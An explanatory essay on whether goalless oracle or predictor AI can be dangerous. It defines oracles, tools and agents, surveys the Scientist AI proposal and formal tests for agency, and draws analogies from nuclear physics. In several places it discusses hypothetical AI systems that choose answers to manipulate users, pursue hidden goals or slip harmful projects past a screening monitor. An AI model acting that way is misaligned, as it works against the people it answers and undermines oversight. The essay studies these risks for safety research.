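# Can an oracle without goals be dangerous? Physical theories, mathematical systems and predictive AI

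## What do "oracle", "tool" and "agent" mean?

In research on the safety of artificial intelligence (AI), an oracle is a system that only answers questions. For well over a decade, researchers have proposed building very capable AI this way, reasoning that a system that only supplies information should be safer than one that acts. Others have replied that a sufficiently capable oracle would need goals of its own, or that its answers could do great harm even if it had none. The two sides often use "oracle", "tool" and "agent" in different senses, and defining these terms resolves part of the disagreement.

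Physical theories, proof checkers and neural networks can all be used to answer questions. An astronomer can use Newton's theory of gravitation to predict an eclipse. She starts with the positions and velocities of the Sun, Earth and Moon, computes how strongly each pulls on the others, and calculates where all three will be a short time later. She repeats this until the Moon's shadow touches the Earth, which gives her the place and time of the eclipse. A proof checker is a program that tests whether each line of a mathematical proof, written in a formal language, follows from earlier lines by a permitted rule, and then returns a yes or a no. A large neural network trained to output probabilities can take a statement such as "this drug lowers blood pressure in adults over sixty" and return a number between 0 and 1.

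All three only give answers, and any further effect comes from a person or another machine using the answer. Otherwise they have little in common. Newton wrote his law down, and anyone who knows some algebra can read it. Programmers wrote the proof checker's rules, and a mathematician who distrusts a verdict can work through the same steps by hand. Nobody wrote the network's rules, which are contained in a huge collection of numbers that an automatic procedure adjusted, and the developers cannot simply read off how those numbers produce an answer. The network also takes a much wider range of questions. Newton's law covers bodies under gravity and the checker covers proofs in one formal language, while the network accepts anything that can be put in a sentence, including sentences about what people will do.

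Even the physical theory is less transparent in use than on paper. In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025) point out that the laws of physics take very few bits to write down, but computing exact answers from them, such as the properties of a molecule, is infeasible. Physicists approximate these answers with simulations that require a lot of computation or with large neural networks, so the predictions of a readable law may come from a system that nobody can interpret.

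### Oracle, predictor, tool and agent

An **oracle** is a system whose only effect on the world is through its answers to questions. This is close to the definition of "Oracle AI" in *Thinking Inside the Box* (Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom, 2012). It is not the oracle of computability theory, an imaginary black box that instantly solves a given problem, even one that no computer could solve. An oracle need not be very intelligent. *Superintelligence 15*, Katja Grace's reading guide to a chapter of Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*, describes the pocket calculator as an oracle that is already superhuman in a narrow field. But an oracle narrow enough to trust easily may be too narrow for what people want it to do. *Oracle*, an entry in the online reference work Arbital, gives the example of a machine that reports whether a theorem has a proof in Zermelo-Fraenkel set theory, the usual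 axioms of mathematics. According to the entry, such a machine might be safe, but nobody can see how to "save the world" with it.

A **predictor** is an oracle whose answers are probabilities of stated events. The neural network above is a predictor. The proof checker is an oracle but not a predictor, because it gives verdicts rather than probabilities.

A **tool** is a system that computes a result for a user, who decides what to do with it. The standard example is Google Maps, which Holden Karnofsky, then co-executive director of the charity evaluator GiveWell, described in *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)*. Google Maps scores possible routes by distance and likely traffic and displays the best. The user can follow the route, ignore it or change the settings.

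An **agent** is a system that selects its outputs for the effects they will have on the world. Karnofsky illustrated the difference between a tool and an agent with two short programs. Both first calculate which action would maximise some quantity, given the data. The tool then displays the calculation in a form the user can follow, along with the action's probable effects and other actions that score well. The agent instead carries out the action. Because the calculation is the same in both, a programmer can turn one into the other by changing the second step.

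These terms describe different things, though people often confuse them. "Oracle" describes the channel between a system and the world, while "agent" describes how the system's outputs are selected, so a system can be both. For example, a financial adviser program might only answer questions, but pick each answer by how much it will raise its owner's share price. The program is an oracle because it affects the world only through its answers, and an agent because it selects those answers for their effects. In Grace's summary of Bostrom's chapter, an oracle may be either a tool with nothing agent-like about it or a rational agent that can act only by answering. An oracle can also fail to be a tool, if its answers go straight into an automatic trading program and no user decides anything. "An oracle without goals" therefore refers only to answering systems that are not agents.

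Agency may be a matter of degree. In the 2025 paper, Bengio and colleagues break it into three ingredients. Intelligence is the ability to acquire knowledge and reason with it. Affordances are the actions open to a system; they hold that a person with locked-in syndrome can be highly intelligent and have none. Goal-directedness is having preferences about how the world turns out, as when a chess program's moves favour winning over losing. They argue that an AI needs all three to cause a loss of human control, so removing any one would prevent most such cases. The next section discusses the harder question of whether anyone can measure goal-directedness from outside.

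### Training, prior and posterior

A neural network is, in effect, a very long formula with adjustable numbers called parameters. To train one, developers choose a loss, which is a rule that assigns a penalty to the network's output on an example. A training program runs the network on examples with known answers, works out which small change to each parameter would lower the penalty, makes those changes, and repeats this many times.

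The usual loss for a predictor is the negative logarithm of the probability that the network gave to what actually happened. If it rains, the loss is about 0.11 for a network that gave rain a probability of 0.9, 0.69 for one that gave it 0.5, and 2.30 for one that gave it 0.1, so the loss is large for confident mistakes. Over many examples, the average loss is lowest when the network's probabilities match the real frequencies. The loss depends only on the network's outputs, so two networks can have the same loss on every training example even if they compute those outputs differently. They may then give different answers to a question that wasn't in the training data.

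Bengio and colleagues use this kind of loss to show where they think preference enters. They say that a classifier that learns under the plain logarithmic loss has no goal, because the loss follows from the mere fact of making observations, but that a classifier whose developers count one class double does have a preference. If two classes are equally common and errors on one are penalised twice as heavily, the classifier gets the lowest average penalty by reporting a probability of two-thirds for that class instead of one-half. This is a rather thin sort of preference. They define preference as favouring one outcome in the environment over another, and a skewed report falls short of that, since the calculation covers only the report and not what people will do on reading it. The classifier is therefore biased, but not yet an agent in the sense given above.

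The loss pushes a network towards good probabilities, and Bayes' rule gives one account of what a good probability is. It starts from a **prior**, the probability of each theory before the data come in. It multiplies each prior by the likelihood, the probability that the theory assigned to the observed data. Rescaling the products so that they add up to one gives the **posterior**.

Suppose a coin is either fair or weighted to land heads nine times in ten. The 2025 paper describes a prior that favors simpler theories by halving a theory's probability for every extra bit needed to write it down. If the weighted-coin theory takes two bits more than the fair-coin theory, the priors are 4 to 1, or 0.8 for fair and 0.2 for weighted. The coin then lands heads three times in a row, which has probability 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.125 if it is fair and 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.729 if it is weighted. Multiplying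 each prior by the matching probability gives 0.100 and 0.146, which rescale to posteriors of 0.41 for fair and 0.59 for weighted. The predicted probability of heads on the next toss is the average of the two theories' predictions, weighted by their posteriors: 0.41 × 0.5 + 0.59 × 0.9, or about 0.74. This falls between the 0.5 and 0.9 that the theories give separately because three tosses leave it uncertain which theory is right.

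Doing this exactly takes a minute with two theories but is impossible with every theory that could explain a library of scientific data. The practical proposal is therefore to train a network to approximate the answers that follow from the posterior.

### A short history of the oracle idea

*Oracle AI*, an entry on the online forum LessWrong, credits Bostrom with the name and notes that people have often proposed oracles as a solution. In their 2012 paper, Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom started from the worry that a superintelligent system could steer the future according to flawed motivations. They concluded that an oracle might be safer than an unrestricted AI but could still be dangerous.

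Karnofsky published his essay the same year, as a critique of the Singularity Institute, a charity that worked on the dangers of advanced AI. He complained, among other things, that people discussing Oracle AI assumed an agent "trapped in a box", with a drive of its own that people would have to restrain. He described a tool with no such drive. It might misread a question and rank the wrong option first, but he saw no reason to expect it to deceive people.

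Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher at the Singularity Institute, had already given a reason to doubt that such a thing could exist. In a passage that Grace reprints, he argued that good answers are a tiny fraction of all possible answers, so a system that finds them must be optimising powerfully, and that means having goals. An argument on LessWrong goes one step further: a system with the goal of correct beliefs could find more computing power useful, and might turn everything around it into computers to get it. That extra step needs its own defence, because the eclipse calculation also picks one answer out of a vast number of wrong ones, without any tendency to acquire a bigger computer. Yudkowsky has to show why great capability would lead a system from selecting among answers to selecting among states of the world.

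Later proposals moved away from treating the AI as a captive mind. *Reframing Superintelligence* (Drexler, 2019) questioned whether advanced AI should be modelled as a single rational agent. In *AI Scientists* (2023), Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, proposed a design with two networks, which he compared to a pure physicist who reads everything and never runs an experiment. The first network, the "AI Scientist", generates theories in proportion to their posterior probability given the data. The second answers questions by averaging over those theories, as in the coin example. Bengio called it the "AI Agent" because a person can ask it how to achieve a goal and then act on the reply. He considered the AI Scientist the safer of the two.

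The labels had shifted by 2025, when Bengio and colleagues described their "Scientist AI" as non-agentic and presented this as an advantage. The system contains both parts, a world model that proposes theories and an "inference machine" that answers questions, and the inference machine does much the same job as the component called an agent in 2023. Both labels are defensible, because an answering network does not choose its answers for their effects, but someone would need one to build an agent.

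In the latest version, *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026) limit their claim to the predictor itself. They base it on a training process that never favours a model for the effects its answers would have once it is deployed. Any agency that a user needs goes into a scaffold, which is ordinary code that determines what to ask the model and what to do with its answers. They acknowledge that their guarantees do not stop anyone from using the predictor as part of an agent.

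### What "poses a risk" can mean

Four different things can lie behind the claim that an oracle is dangerous, and the following sections take them in turn.

People can misuse an oracle. A town can use an accurate eclipse table to plan a festival, and a raiding party can use the same table to find out when it will be dark. Grace, summarizing Bostrom, writes that an oracle may be open to misuse even when it works exactly as intended. Bengio and colleagues expect that their own design could also be misused, for example to design biological weapons or produce tailored election propaganda.

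An oracle can be wrong. If an eclipse table uses the wrong starting position for the Moon, it puts the shadow over the wrong town, and people who trust it look straight at an uncovered Sun. For neural networks, the main concern in the 2025 paper is confident error. Suppose two theories explain the data equally well, and a proposed action has a 40 per cent chance of doing serious harm under one and no chance under the other. Averaging over both gives a posterior probability of 20 per cent. But ordinary training can leave a network relying on only one theory, and if that theory predicts no harm, the network reports no danger. In the 2026 paper, Bengio and colleagues call a predictor honest if its outputs depend only on its prior, its data and the class of models, and not on what the outputs might achieve. Such a predictor can still be wrong if it had too little data or a bad prior.

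An oracle's correct answers can change events. A forecast of traffic jams along an eclipse's path may send drivers elsewhere, and an election forecast may sway voters, though no forecast can change the eclipse itself. These effects can occur without anyone misusing the oracle, and a forecast may even come true because people believed it.

It can also work against its users by giving answers that steer them towards an outcome they would have refused. Most of the literature on advanced AI focuses on this danger, which is the only one of the four that requires goals. An eclipse table has no goals, so it can do damage only in the other three ways, through what its readers do with it.

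Bengio and colleagues' 2026 safety argument addresses only this danger. They say it doesn't cover deliberate misuse or honest mistakes, so it claims less than the everyday meaning of "safe" would suggest. They also suggest that an observer could recognise a system working against its users because it would reliably produce a result that it would almost never reach without aiming for it. For example, suppose an AI that screens requests for danger makes independent errors and wrongly passes one dangerous request in a hundred. A harmful project that needs ten wrong passes in a row would get them with a probability of one in a hundred billion billion. If the project repeatedly gets through, chance is an unlikely explanation.

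That calculation assumes that the errors are independent, which they may not be. A screening system with no data on a whole class of poisons would approve all ten requests without having a goal, so its record can look the same as that of a system with a hidden goal.

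## Where does a tool end and an agent begin?

An agent, as defined above, selects its outputs for the effects they will have on the world. Researchers have proposed several ways to find out how a system selects its outputs, and they disagree even about simple machines. Four examples show where they differ: a printed tide table, which gives the height of the sea at a harbour for each hour of the year; a thermostat, which turns on a heater when the room is colder than its setting; a program that ranks the legal moves in a chess position from best to worst; and a question-answering model, a large neural network that replies to questions in text. The tide table is the closest of the four to a physical theory, since its numbers follow from the motions of the Moon and Sun.

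### Explaining a system by its goals

The philosopher Daniel Dennett drew the line between tools and agents according to how people explain a system. *Agents and Devices* (Orseau, McGill and Legg, 2018) describes the two strategies he contrasted. Someone who takes the physical stance predicts a system's behaviour from its physical make-up and the laws of physics. Someone who takes the **intentional stance** treats the system as a rational agent, asks what it believes and wants, and predicts that it will do whatever serves those wants. On Dennett's view, people are justified in attributing goals to a system to the extent that doing so helps them predict its behaviour.

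The intentional stance is useless for a falling stone. Saying that the stone "wants" to reach the ground doesn't explain why it follows a parabola, which Newton's laws give directly. Similarly, a sailor who imagined that the tide table wanted to keep ships safe would still have to calculate the tides to know what it would print. The thermostat is a borderline case, because "if the room is too cold, start heating" and "keep the room near the set temperature" are about equally simple descriptions of it. Dennett considered it the simplest artefact that can support the intentional stance.

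The intentional stance describes the chess program much better than a mechanical description does. Orseau and colleagues discuss a similar system, the policy network in the go program AlphaGo, which plays at a high level even without searching ahead. A mechanical description of it would be mostly a long list of apparently arbitrary numbers, while "it wants to win at go" takes a few words. "It tries to give true answers" is a similarly short description of a good question-answering model. But that goal concerns only the answers, not their effects. The intentional stance can therefore suit a system that is not an agent in the sense used here.

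Orseau and colleagues turned Dennett's idea into a calculation. They describe a device by a rule that leads from inputs to outputs, and an agent by a goal, together with the assumption that it usually takes the best action for that goal. An observer starts with a probability of one-half for each kind of system, works out how probable the observed behaviour is under each, and applies Bayes' rule:

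P(agent | behaviour) = P(behaviour | agent) / [P(behaviour | agent) + P(behaviour | device)]

One test compared a device model and an agent model of a triangle that an experimenter moved around a small grid with walls and four coloured balloons. In the device model, the triangle's moves could depend only on the square ahead and its last move. In the agent model, the triangle had four possible goals, one for each balloon. When the triangle went straight to the magenta balloon, the agent model made its path about 940 times as probable as the device model did. When it ran in circles for 25 steps, the device model made its path over a hundred million times as probable as the agent model did. The triangle still counted as an agent when it took 66 steps to reach a balloon that was 36 steps away, because the balloon was hard to reach by accident. When the triangle followed the walls, a rule for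 turning at a wall explained its path better, although it might have seemed to want to avoid them.

The method gave a random walk a 92 per cent probability of coming from a device, although neither model fit it well. The calculation allows only two answers, so a high probability for one may only mean that the other fits worse. The tide table is a device by this method, and so is a physical theory, which is already a rule from inputs to outputs. The thermostat is near the middle. The chess program probably counts as an agent, if the observer includes winning among the possible goals. The result for the question-answering model depends heavily on which goals the observer considers and how complicated a mechanical rule they can handle. Orseau and colleagues accept this and call the probability subjective.

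### Whether a system would have adapted

*Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) defines an agent as a system that would have followed a different policy if its actions had produced different effects. A policy is the rule that connects what a system observes with what it does. The paper gives the example of a rock that happens to be exactly the right size to block a pipe. The rock is not an agent, because it would have been the same size if the pipe had been wider. But an observer who considers only what the rock does could mistake it for an agent that aims to stop the water.

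Their main example is a mouse on the middle square of three. The floor is icy, so the mouse ends up on the side it chose with probability 0.75 and slips to the other side otherwise. The cheese is on the right with probability 0.9. The mouse therefore gets the cheese with probability 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.70 if it chooses right, and 0.30 if it chooses left. Suppose an experimenter instead puts the cheese on the left with probability 0.9 and gives the mouse enough trials to learn this. If the mouse switches to choosing left, it has adapted, so it counts as an agent.

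The formal definition uses the term "mechanism" for the rule that determines the value of a variable. A variable D is a decision, and W is something it aims at, if two conditions hold:

- D's mechanism changes when W's mechanism changes, even if W no longer affects anything else.
- D's mechanism stops responding to W's when D no longer affects anything.

The condition on W separates ends from means. The mouse responds to how slippery the ice is only because its position determines whether it gets the cheese, and it would ignore the ice otherwise. The condition on D rules out responses unrelated to the system's own effects.

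By this definition, a thermostat on its own is not an agent. If someone rewires the heater so that it cools the room, the thermostat will still switch it on when the room is cold. Its designers would have built it differently had they known about the change, so the thermostat and its design process together do form an agent. Kenton and colleagues apply the same reasoning to reinforcement learning, in which a training program adjusts a network towards outputs that earn a reward. The finished network generally isn't an agent, because it won't change if its actions start to have different effects, but the network and its training together are. They consider it a substantive finding that simple agents get much of their goal-directedness from the process that created them.

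A chess program that reads the rules and searches ahead would rank the moves differently if someone changed the rules. But it would change its ranking even if nobody ever played a move it recommended, so it fails the condition on D. A fixed network trained on ordinary chess wouldn't adapt to the new rules at all.

Whether a predictor counts as an agent can depend on whether the analysis includes a score for its accuracy. Many reinforcement learning systems contain a "critic", a component that predicts how much reward each action will bring. Kenton and colleagues score the critic by the negative of the squared difference between its prediction and the actual reward, and their procedure identifies it as an agent that aims to maximize that score. By the same reasoning, a question-answering model together with training that grades its accuracy is an agent that aims at accuracy, and so is a tide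 table together with the people who check it against the sea. If the diagram leaves out the score, the procedure may no longer identify these as agents. Kenton and colleagues acknowledge that what counts as a decision or a goal depends on the choice of variables.

A system's history can matter even when its design looks harmless. Earlier researchers proposed a content recommender that maximises the clicks predicted by a model of the user's original opinions, and argued that it would have no incentive to change those opinions. Kenton and colleagues point out that developers usually fit such a model to data on past users. If people began to react differently to recommendations, the data would change, then the model, and then the recommendations. The recommender would be adapting to its influence on people, which the earlier researchers' diagram of the system did not show.

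Physical laws lie at the opposite extreme. The relation between altitude and air temperature is the same in a flat country as in a mountainous one, whereas an agent's rule changes with its circumstances. Kenton and colleagues found no agents when they applied their procedure to a simple chain of the kind a physical theory describes, in which one thing causes another, which causes a third, and no mechanism responds to any other.

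### Measuring how well a goal predicts behaviour

Kenton and colleagues' definition gives a yes or a no. MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, replaced this with a number, maximum entropy goal-directedness (MEG). They start from a utility function, which assigns a value to each outcome, and measure how much better the hypothesis that a system is pursuing that utility predicts its behaviour than random guessing would. For a system with policy π and a utility function U,

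MEG(π, U) = max over q of the average, under π, of Σ [log q(action | observation) − log(1/n)]

where n is the number of available actions and the sum runs over the system's decisions. Each q is a model of an agent that pursues U with a certain level of skill and is otherwise as random as possible. For a single decision, q gives each action a probability proportional to exp(β × expected utility). When β is zero the model chooses at random, and as β grows it chooses the best action more and more reliably. Including every level of skill means that a clumsy agent can still count as goal-directed.

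In their simplest example, a mouse sees whether the cheese is to its left or right and moves towards it eight times in ten. Getting the cheese is worth 1 and missing it −1. The model that fits best has β = log 2, which gives a move towards the cheese a probability of 2 / (2 + 0.5) = 0.8. The average logarithm of the probability it gives to the mouse's moves is 0.8 × log 0.8 + 0.2 × log 0.2 = −0.50, compared with −0.69 for a coin toss, so MEG is 0.19. A mouse that moves at random scores 0. A mouse that always goes to the cheese scores 0.69, the most possible with two options, and so does one that always runs away from it, because always running away is just as unlikely to happen by accident.

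Hard goals provide more evidence of agency than easy ones. In a small grid with a cliff, MacDermott and colleagues calculated the score of the best possible policy for reaching a goal area. The score fell from 37.8 for a one-square area to 16.8 for a three-square area, because more policies reach a larger target. When they searched over many possible utility functions, the score stayed between 32 and 36, because the policy always headed for the nearest squares and a narrower goal predicted it well.

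On this measure the thermostat, which Kenton and colleagues would not call an agent, gets the highest possible score for each decision, since we can predict every switch by assuming its goal is to keep the room near the setting. The chess program's score depends on how people use its rankings. MacDermott and colleagues proved that a system has a MEG of zero for any outcome it cannot influence, so the program scores zero for winning if nobody reads its rankings. If someone always plays its top move, it can score close to the maximum.

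A tide table scores zero for the height of the sea, which it cannot affect, but it may score very high for the safety of ships. If ships arrive safely only when the printed height is correct, a system aiming for safe arrivals would also print correct heights. Any accurate physical theory has the same problem, since true predictions are useful for many purposes. Kenton and colleagues' question distinguishes a system that aims for safety from one that only reports heights. If captains all began subtracting a metre from the printed figure, the first would add a metre to compensate, while the tide table would stay the same. MacDermott and colleagues say that considering such changes might help distinguish true goals from spurious ones, but leave this to future work.

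The question-answering model is harder to score. Any system with fixed responses can be predicted perfectly by assuming that it aims to give exactly those responses, so MacDermott and colleagues warn that measuring a language model against its own text would reveal little. An investigator has to choose some other outcome, such as users' opinions, and be able to run different policies to see how they affect it. Records of past conversations are not enough. A low score may only mean that the investigator chose the wrong outcome, so the measure is better at finding a suspected goal than at showing that a model has none.

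### Three pillars, each a matter of degree

LawZero, the organisation developing the Scientist AI, defines agency by affordances and intelligence as well as goal-directedness. Bengio and colleagues described these three ingredients in 2025. *The Scientist AI* (Fornasiere, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) calls them pillars, treats each as a matter of degree, and counts a system as agentic to the extent that it scores high on all three. A weighing scale, which can only display a number, has fewer affordances than a language model that can send emails and run code.

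The tide table has almost no intelligence, goals or affordances. The thermostat has a single affordance, a preference about temperature and hardly any intelligence. The chess program is intelligent within a narrow field and can only display its rankings of moves. It is debatable whether a program that only rates moves has a goal. The question-answering model may be highly intelligent but acts only through its answers, so its agency depends mostly on its goals. According to Fornasiere and colleagues, a language model trained to match the distribution of human text has no goal as a predictor, but reinforcement learning, instruction tuning or a scaffold can easily give it one. It may also behave like an agent because it imitates text written by people, who are agents.

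The Scientist AI is meant to be highly intelligent, but its designers limit the other two pillars by restricting its affordances to answering and aiming to train it in a way that avoids goals. Fornasiere and colleagues take the laws of physics as their model. Gravity pulls an apple down the same way whether the person asleep under the tree is good or bad. They add that if two theories fit all past observations equally well, the Scientist AI has no drive to run an experiment to find out which is right.

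The pillars explain why a clever system might be safe, but there are no units for measuring them, so nobody can say how much of one makes up for a shortage of another. Limiting an oracle's affordances also provides less safety than it may appear to, because an answer to a minister or a general can have enormous effects. When an oracle advises people like that, most of its safety has to come from its lack of goals.

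Computer scientists who build agents use a more demanding definition. *Agency as a New Organizing Abstraction for Computer Science* (2026) requires an agent to be persistent, autonomous and goal-directed, and to operate in an open environment, where no complete model of the task is available. None of the four examples clearly qualifies. A thermostat runs for years without help, but its environment consists of a single number, the temperature. A question-answering model that forgets each conversation does not persist. The definition helps engineers classify what they are building, but a system that does not meet it could still choose its answers to manipulate its readers.

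### When a classifier of chess moves becomes a player

Readers of the 2025 proposal by Bengio and colleagues objected that its distinction between agents and non-agents was too sharp. The proposal counts a chess-playing AI as goal-directed and a classifier trained with the plain logarithmic loss as having no goal. But a developer could use that loss to train a classifier that labels chess moves as good or bad. If the developer then treats its outputs as moves and plays the best one each turn, the classifier is a chess player, although nothing inside it has changed. Similarly, a language model that carries out tasks can be described as only predicting the next word. Describing a system as only a classifier or a predictor therefore doesn't show that it is harmless.

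The formal work gives this some support. Orseau and colleagues use the same symbols for devices and agents, and note that people usually call an agent's inputs "observations" and its outputs "actions". One could push the objection further and call any oracle an agent whose actions are pieces of text, because its answers can have lasting effects on the world, and those effects can change what people ask next.

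That is a good reason not to assume a system is safe because it "only" produces text, but it is too broad as a definition of an agent. A tide table can also have lasting effects. Engineers may use this year's table to decide where to build a sea wall, and the wall may change the tides that next year's table must predict. If that makes the table an agent, the word no longer distinguishes a system that steers events from one that merely affects them.

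The better reply to the chess objection is that the difference between a tool and an agent depends on how the outputs were selected. Suppose two programs rank moves equally well. Developers trained one to reproduce grandmasters' ratings of moves, and the other by having it play millions of games and adjusting it towards whatever led to a win. Both now advise a player who always plays the move ranked second. If the developers continue training as before, the program trained on wins will learn to rank the best move second, because doing so now wins games. The program trained on ratings will keep ranking the best move first, because the ratings have not changed. Its outputs do not depend on what anyone does with them, whether people call them moves or classifications.

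This reply defends the classifier but not every system that people might build with it. A classifier connected to a rule that plays its top move still beats its opponents, and the combined system pushes games towards a win. Any oracle can serve some goal in this way once someone puts it in a suitable loop. The grandmasters also rated the moves by how much they help to win, so the classifier has learned what winning requires even though nobody trained it on the results of games. A network that copies an agent's outputs may acquire more of the agent's behaviour than its developers intended.

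Training can also select for effects more or less strongly. At one end would be a system that takes many actions a second for years, with a company's share price as its reward. Current language models trained by reinforcement learning on shorter tasks lie in between. At the other end are systems graded on each answer alone, and LawZero tries to keep the Scientist AI there by requiring consequence invariance. Training at that end seems less likely to produce agents, but nobody has shown that it never produces one by accident.

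A physical theory passes this test easily. Astronomers kept Newton's law because it matched the orbits they observed, and the formula doesn't change if gunners use it to aim at a city. An investigator can't tell from a neural network's answers alone whether it was selected for accuracy or for its influence, because both kinds of model could give the same replies to every question anyone has tried. The investigator would also need to know how the developers trained it, and even a complete training record shows only what they rewarded, which may differ from what the network learned to pursue.

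## How can a physical theory contribute to a catastrophe?

A physical theory has no goals, but it can contribute to a disaster in two ways. Its predictions may be right and help someone do deliberate harm, or they may be wrong in an untested situation where people rely on them anyway. The history of nuclear physics includes examples of both.

### From fission to the bomb

In September 1933, the physicist Leo Szilard read in a newspaper that Ernest Rutherford, the leading nuclear physicist of the day, had dismissed the idea of getting useful energy from nuclear reactions as "moonshine". *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (Bostrom, 2019) recounts that Szilard went for a walk out of annoyance and, on the way, thought of the nuclear chain reaction. If a neutron splits a nucleus and this releases more neutrons, they can split further nuclei. If each split releases two neutrons and none are lost,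 one split leads to two, then four, and after ten rounds about a thousand. At the time, nobody knew of an element that would behave this way.

In December 1938, chemists in Berlin found that uranium breaks into lighter elements when neutrons strike it, a process physicists soon named fission. On 2 February 1939 Szilard, by then in New York, wrote to the French nuclear physicist Frédéric Joliot that fission might release neutrons and so make a chain reaction possible. He hoped that physicists in France, Britain and America would discuss the matter privately. A month later, he and a colleague detected the neutrons at Columbia University. According to OSTI's *Leo Szilard*, a US government history, their experiment, Enrico Fermi's in the same building and a third in Paris all showed that fission released about two neutrons for each one absorbed.

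Fermi wanted to publish, but Szilard and Edward Teller objected because they feared that Germany would use the results to build a bomb. *Atomic Energy for Military Purposes*, the official American account of the bomb project, describes how Szilard's group tried to stop publication by voluntary agreement. Leading American and British physicists agreed, but Joliot refused, apparently because one letter on the subject had already been published. The effort largely collapsed. According to Physics Today's *Scientists with a secret*, self-censorship did not become fairly complete until more than a year later.

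Szilard also helped to start the bomb project by writing the 1939 letter, signed by Albert Einstein, that encouraged the United States to build the weapon (National Museum of Nuclear Science & History, *Leo Szilard's Fight to Stop the Bomb*, 2016). He later argued unsuccessfully for demonstrating the bomb over an unpopulated area. The bombs dropped on Hiroshima and Nagasaki killed perhaps 200,000 people. The Soviet Union tested its own bomb four years later, and Bostrom believes it would have taken only a year or two longer without its spies.

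The physics contributed one fact, that fission releases enough neutrons to keep a chain reaction going. That fact is as useful for a power station as for a bomb, and using it for either took decisions, money and factories. Any good laboratory could also have found it. Three experiments showed it at about the same time, so silence at Columbia could have delayed its spread but not prevented it.

### Information hazards

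Bostrom (2011), in *Information Hazards*, calls Szilard's problem an **information hazard**, a risk that arises when true information spreads, or might spread, and may cause harm or help someone cause it. A blueprint for a weapon is a "data hazard". The idea of using fission to make a bomb is an "idea hazard", since a well-prepared reader can work out the details. Even a demonstration reveals that something is possible. Bostrom also describes "development hazards", in which progress in a whole field creates dangerous capabilities, whoever ends up with them. He thinks physicists before the war could perhaps be excused for assuming that nothing very bad could come of basic research, but that scientists today cannot.

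In the 2019 paper, Bostrom describes a dilemma for anyone who wants to contain such a hazard. If Szilard doesn't explain why a result is dangerous, few colleagues will agree to withhold it, but if he does, he spreads the dangerous idea himself.

Bostrom's 2011 paper also contains much of the case against secrecy. He writes that ignorance is often more dangerous than knowledge, and that the best response to an information hazard is frequently to do nothing. Clumsy suppression draws attention, as when the British government tried to ban the memoir *Spycatcher* and turned a rather dull book into a bestseller. People who guard secrets also tend to benefit from them. Bostrom cites Arthur Kantrowitz, who argued that openness produces better results even if military strength is all that matters.

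Calling the 1939 measurements an information hazard also doesn't settle whether Szilard was right to want them kept secret. The concept is broad enough to cover film spoilers as well as the genomes of deadly viruses, and Bostrom did not try to work out how common the harms are or how they compare with the benefits. Nazi Germany gave Szilard a good reason for secrecy, but his plan needed every capable laboratory to cooperate, and a single refusal was enough to end it.

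### Castle Bravo

Bostrom's definition covers only true information, so it leaves out disasters that follow from a wrong prediction. On 1 March 1954 the United States tested a thermonuclear bomb, code-named Castle Bravo, at Bikini Atoll in the Pacific. Bostrom gives the predicted yield as 6 megatons, with a range of 4 to 8, while Brookings' *Castle Bravo* gives roughly 5 to 6. The actual yield was 15 megatons, almost twice the top of Bostrom's range. Fallout poisoned people on islands downwind and the crew of a Japanese fishing boat. The National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *Castle Bravo* (2017) confirms that scientists had expected far less fallout.

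The fuel contained two kinds of lithium, and the scientists assumed that only one would contribute to the explosion, but the other contributed more. The mistake was in how they applied nuclear physics to a new design, not in the basic laws. But people who rely on a prediction receive only the final number, and a wrong number does them the same harm whether the error is in the theory or in the calculation. The stated range allowed for uncertainty about the reactions that the scientists had included, but not for the chance that they had left one out.

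Twelve years earlier, Teller had raised the much worse possibility that a nuclear explosion might set off a self-sustaining reaction in the air or the sea. Calculations indicated that it would not, and the first nuclear test in 1945 confirmed this. Bostrom remarks that we may be lucky that the error was in the Castle Bravo calculation and not in this earlier one. Similarly, he points out that an analysis that gives a physics experiment a negligible chance of destroying the Earth may have a hidden flaw.

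The chance of a flaw can matter more than the calculated risk:

P(disaster) = P(sound) × P(disaster | sound) + P(flawed) × P(disaster | flawed)

Suppose a calculation puts the risk of a catastrophe at one in a billion. If one in a thousand such calculations has a serious flaw, and the risk is one in a hundred when the calculation is flawed, the total risk is about one in 100,000, ten thousand times the calculated figure. Almost all of that risk comes from the possibility of a flaw, so making the same calculation more precise would hardly reduce it. A separate calculation by people who start from different assumptions might reduce it more.

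### The vulnerable world hypothesis

An atomic bomb turned out to need several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are difficult and expensive to make. Bostrom imagines a world where it needed only a battery, some metal and two sheets of glass. In that world, governments might have banned nuclear physics, but somebody would still have worked out how to build a bomb, and many cities would have been destroyed. Physicists did not choose how hard a bomb would be to build, and they could not have known before doing the research.

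Bostrom compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most so far have been white (beneficial), and some grey (mixed). A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it, and he counts scientific ideas as technologies. His **vulnerable world hypothesis** holds that if technological development continues, it will at some point make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless the world leaves the "semi-anarchic default condition", in which states can't reliably prevent crimes by small groups, the world can't reliably solve its collective problems, and people's motives vary so widely that a few would cause mass destruction even at great cost to themselves. By devastation he means something at least as bad as the death of 15 per cent of the world's population, or a fall of more than half in global economic output that lasts over a decade.

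The battery-and-glass bomb is dangerous because so many people could build one. If one person in ten million would destroy a city given the means, the expected number of destroyed cities is 0.0001 when a thousand people have the means and 100 when a billion do.

The world can be vulnerable in Bostrom's sense even if destruction is difficult. A technology might give an advantage to whichever great power strikes first, or let billions of people benefit from actions whose small harms add up, as with greenhouse gas emissions. It might also carry a risk that nobody has noticed. These causes can combine. Bostrom imagines that the wartime physicists had found a 1 per cent chance of igniting the atmosphere and needed ten more years to rule it out. They might have tested the bomb anyway, for fear that Hitler would get one first.

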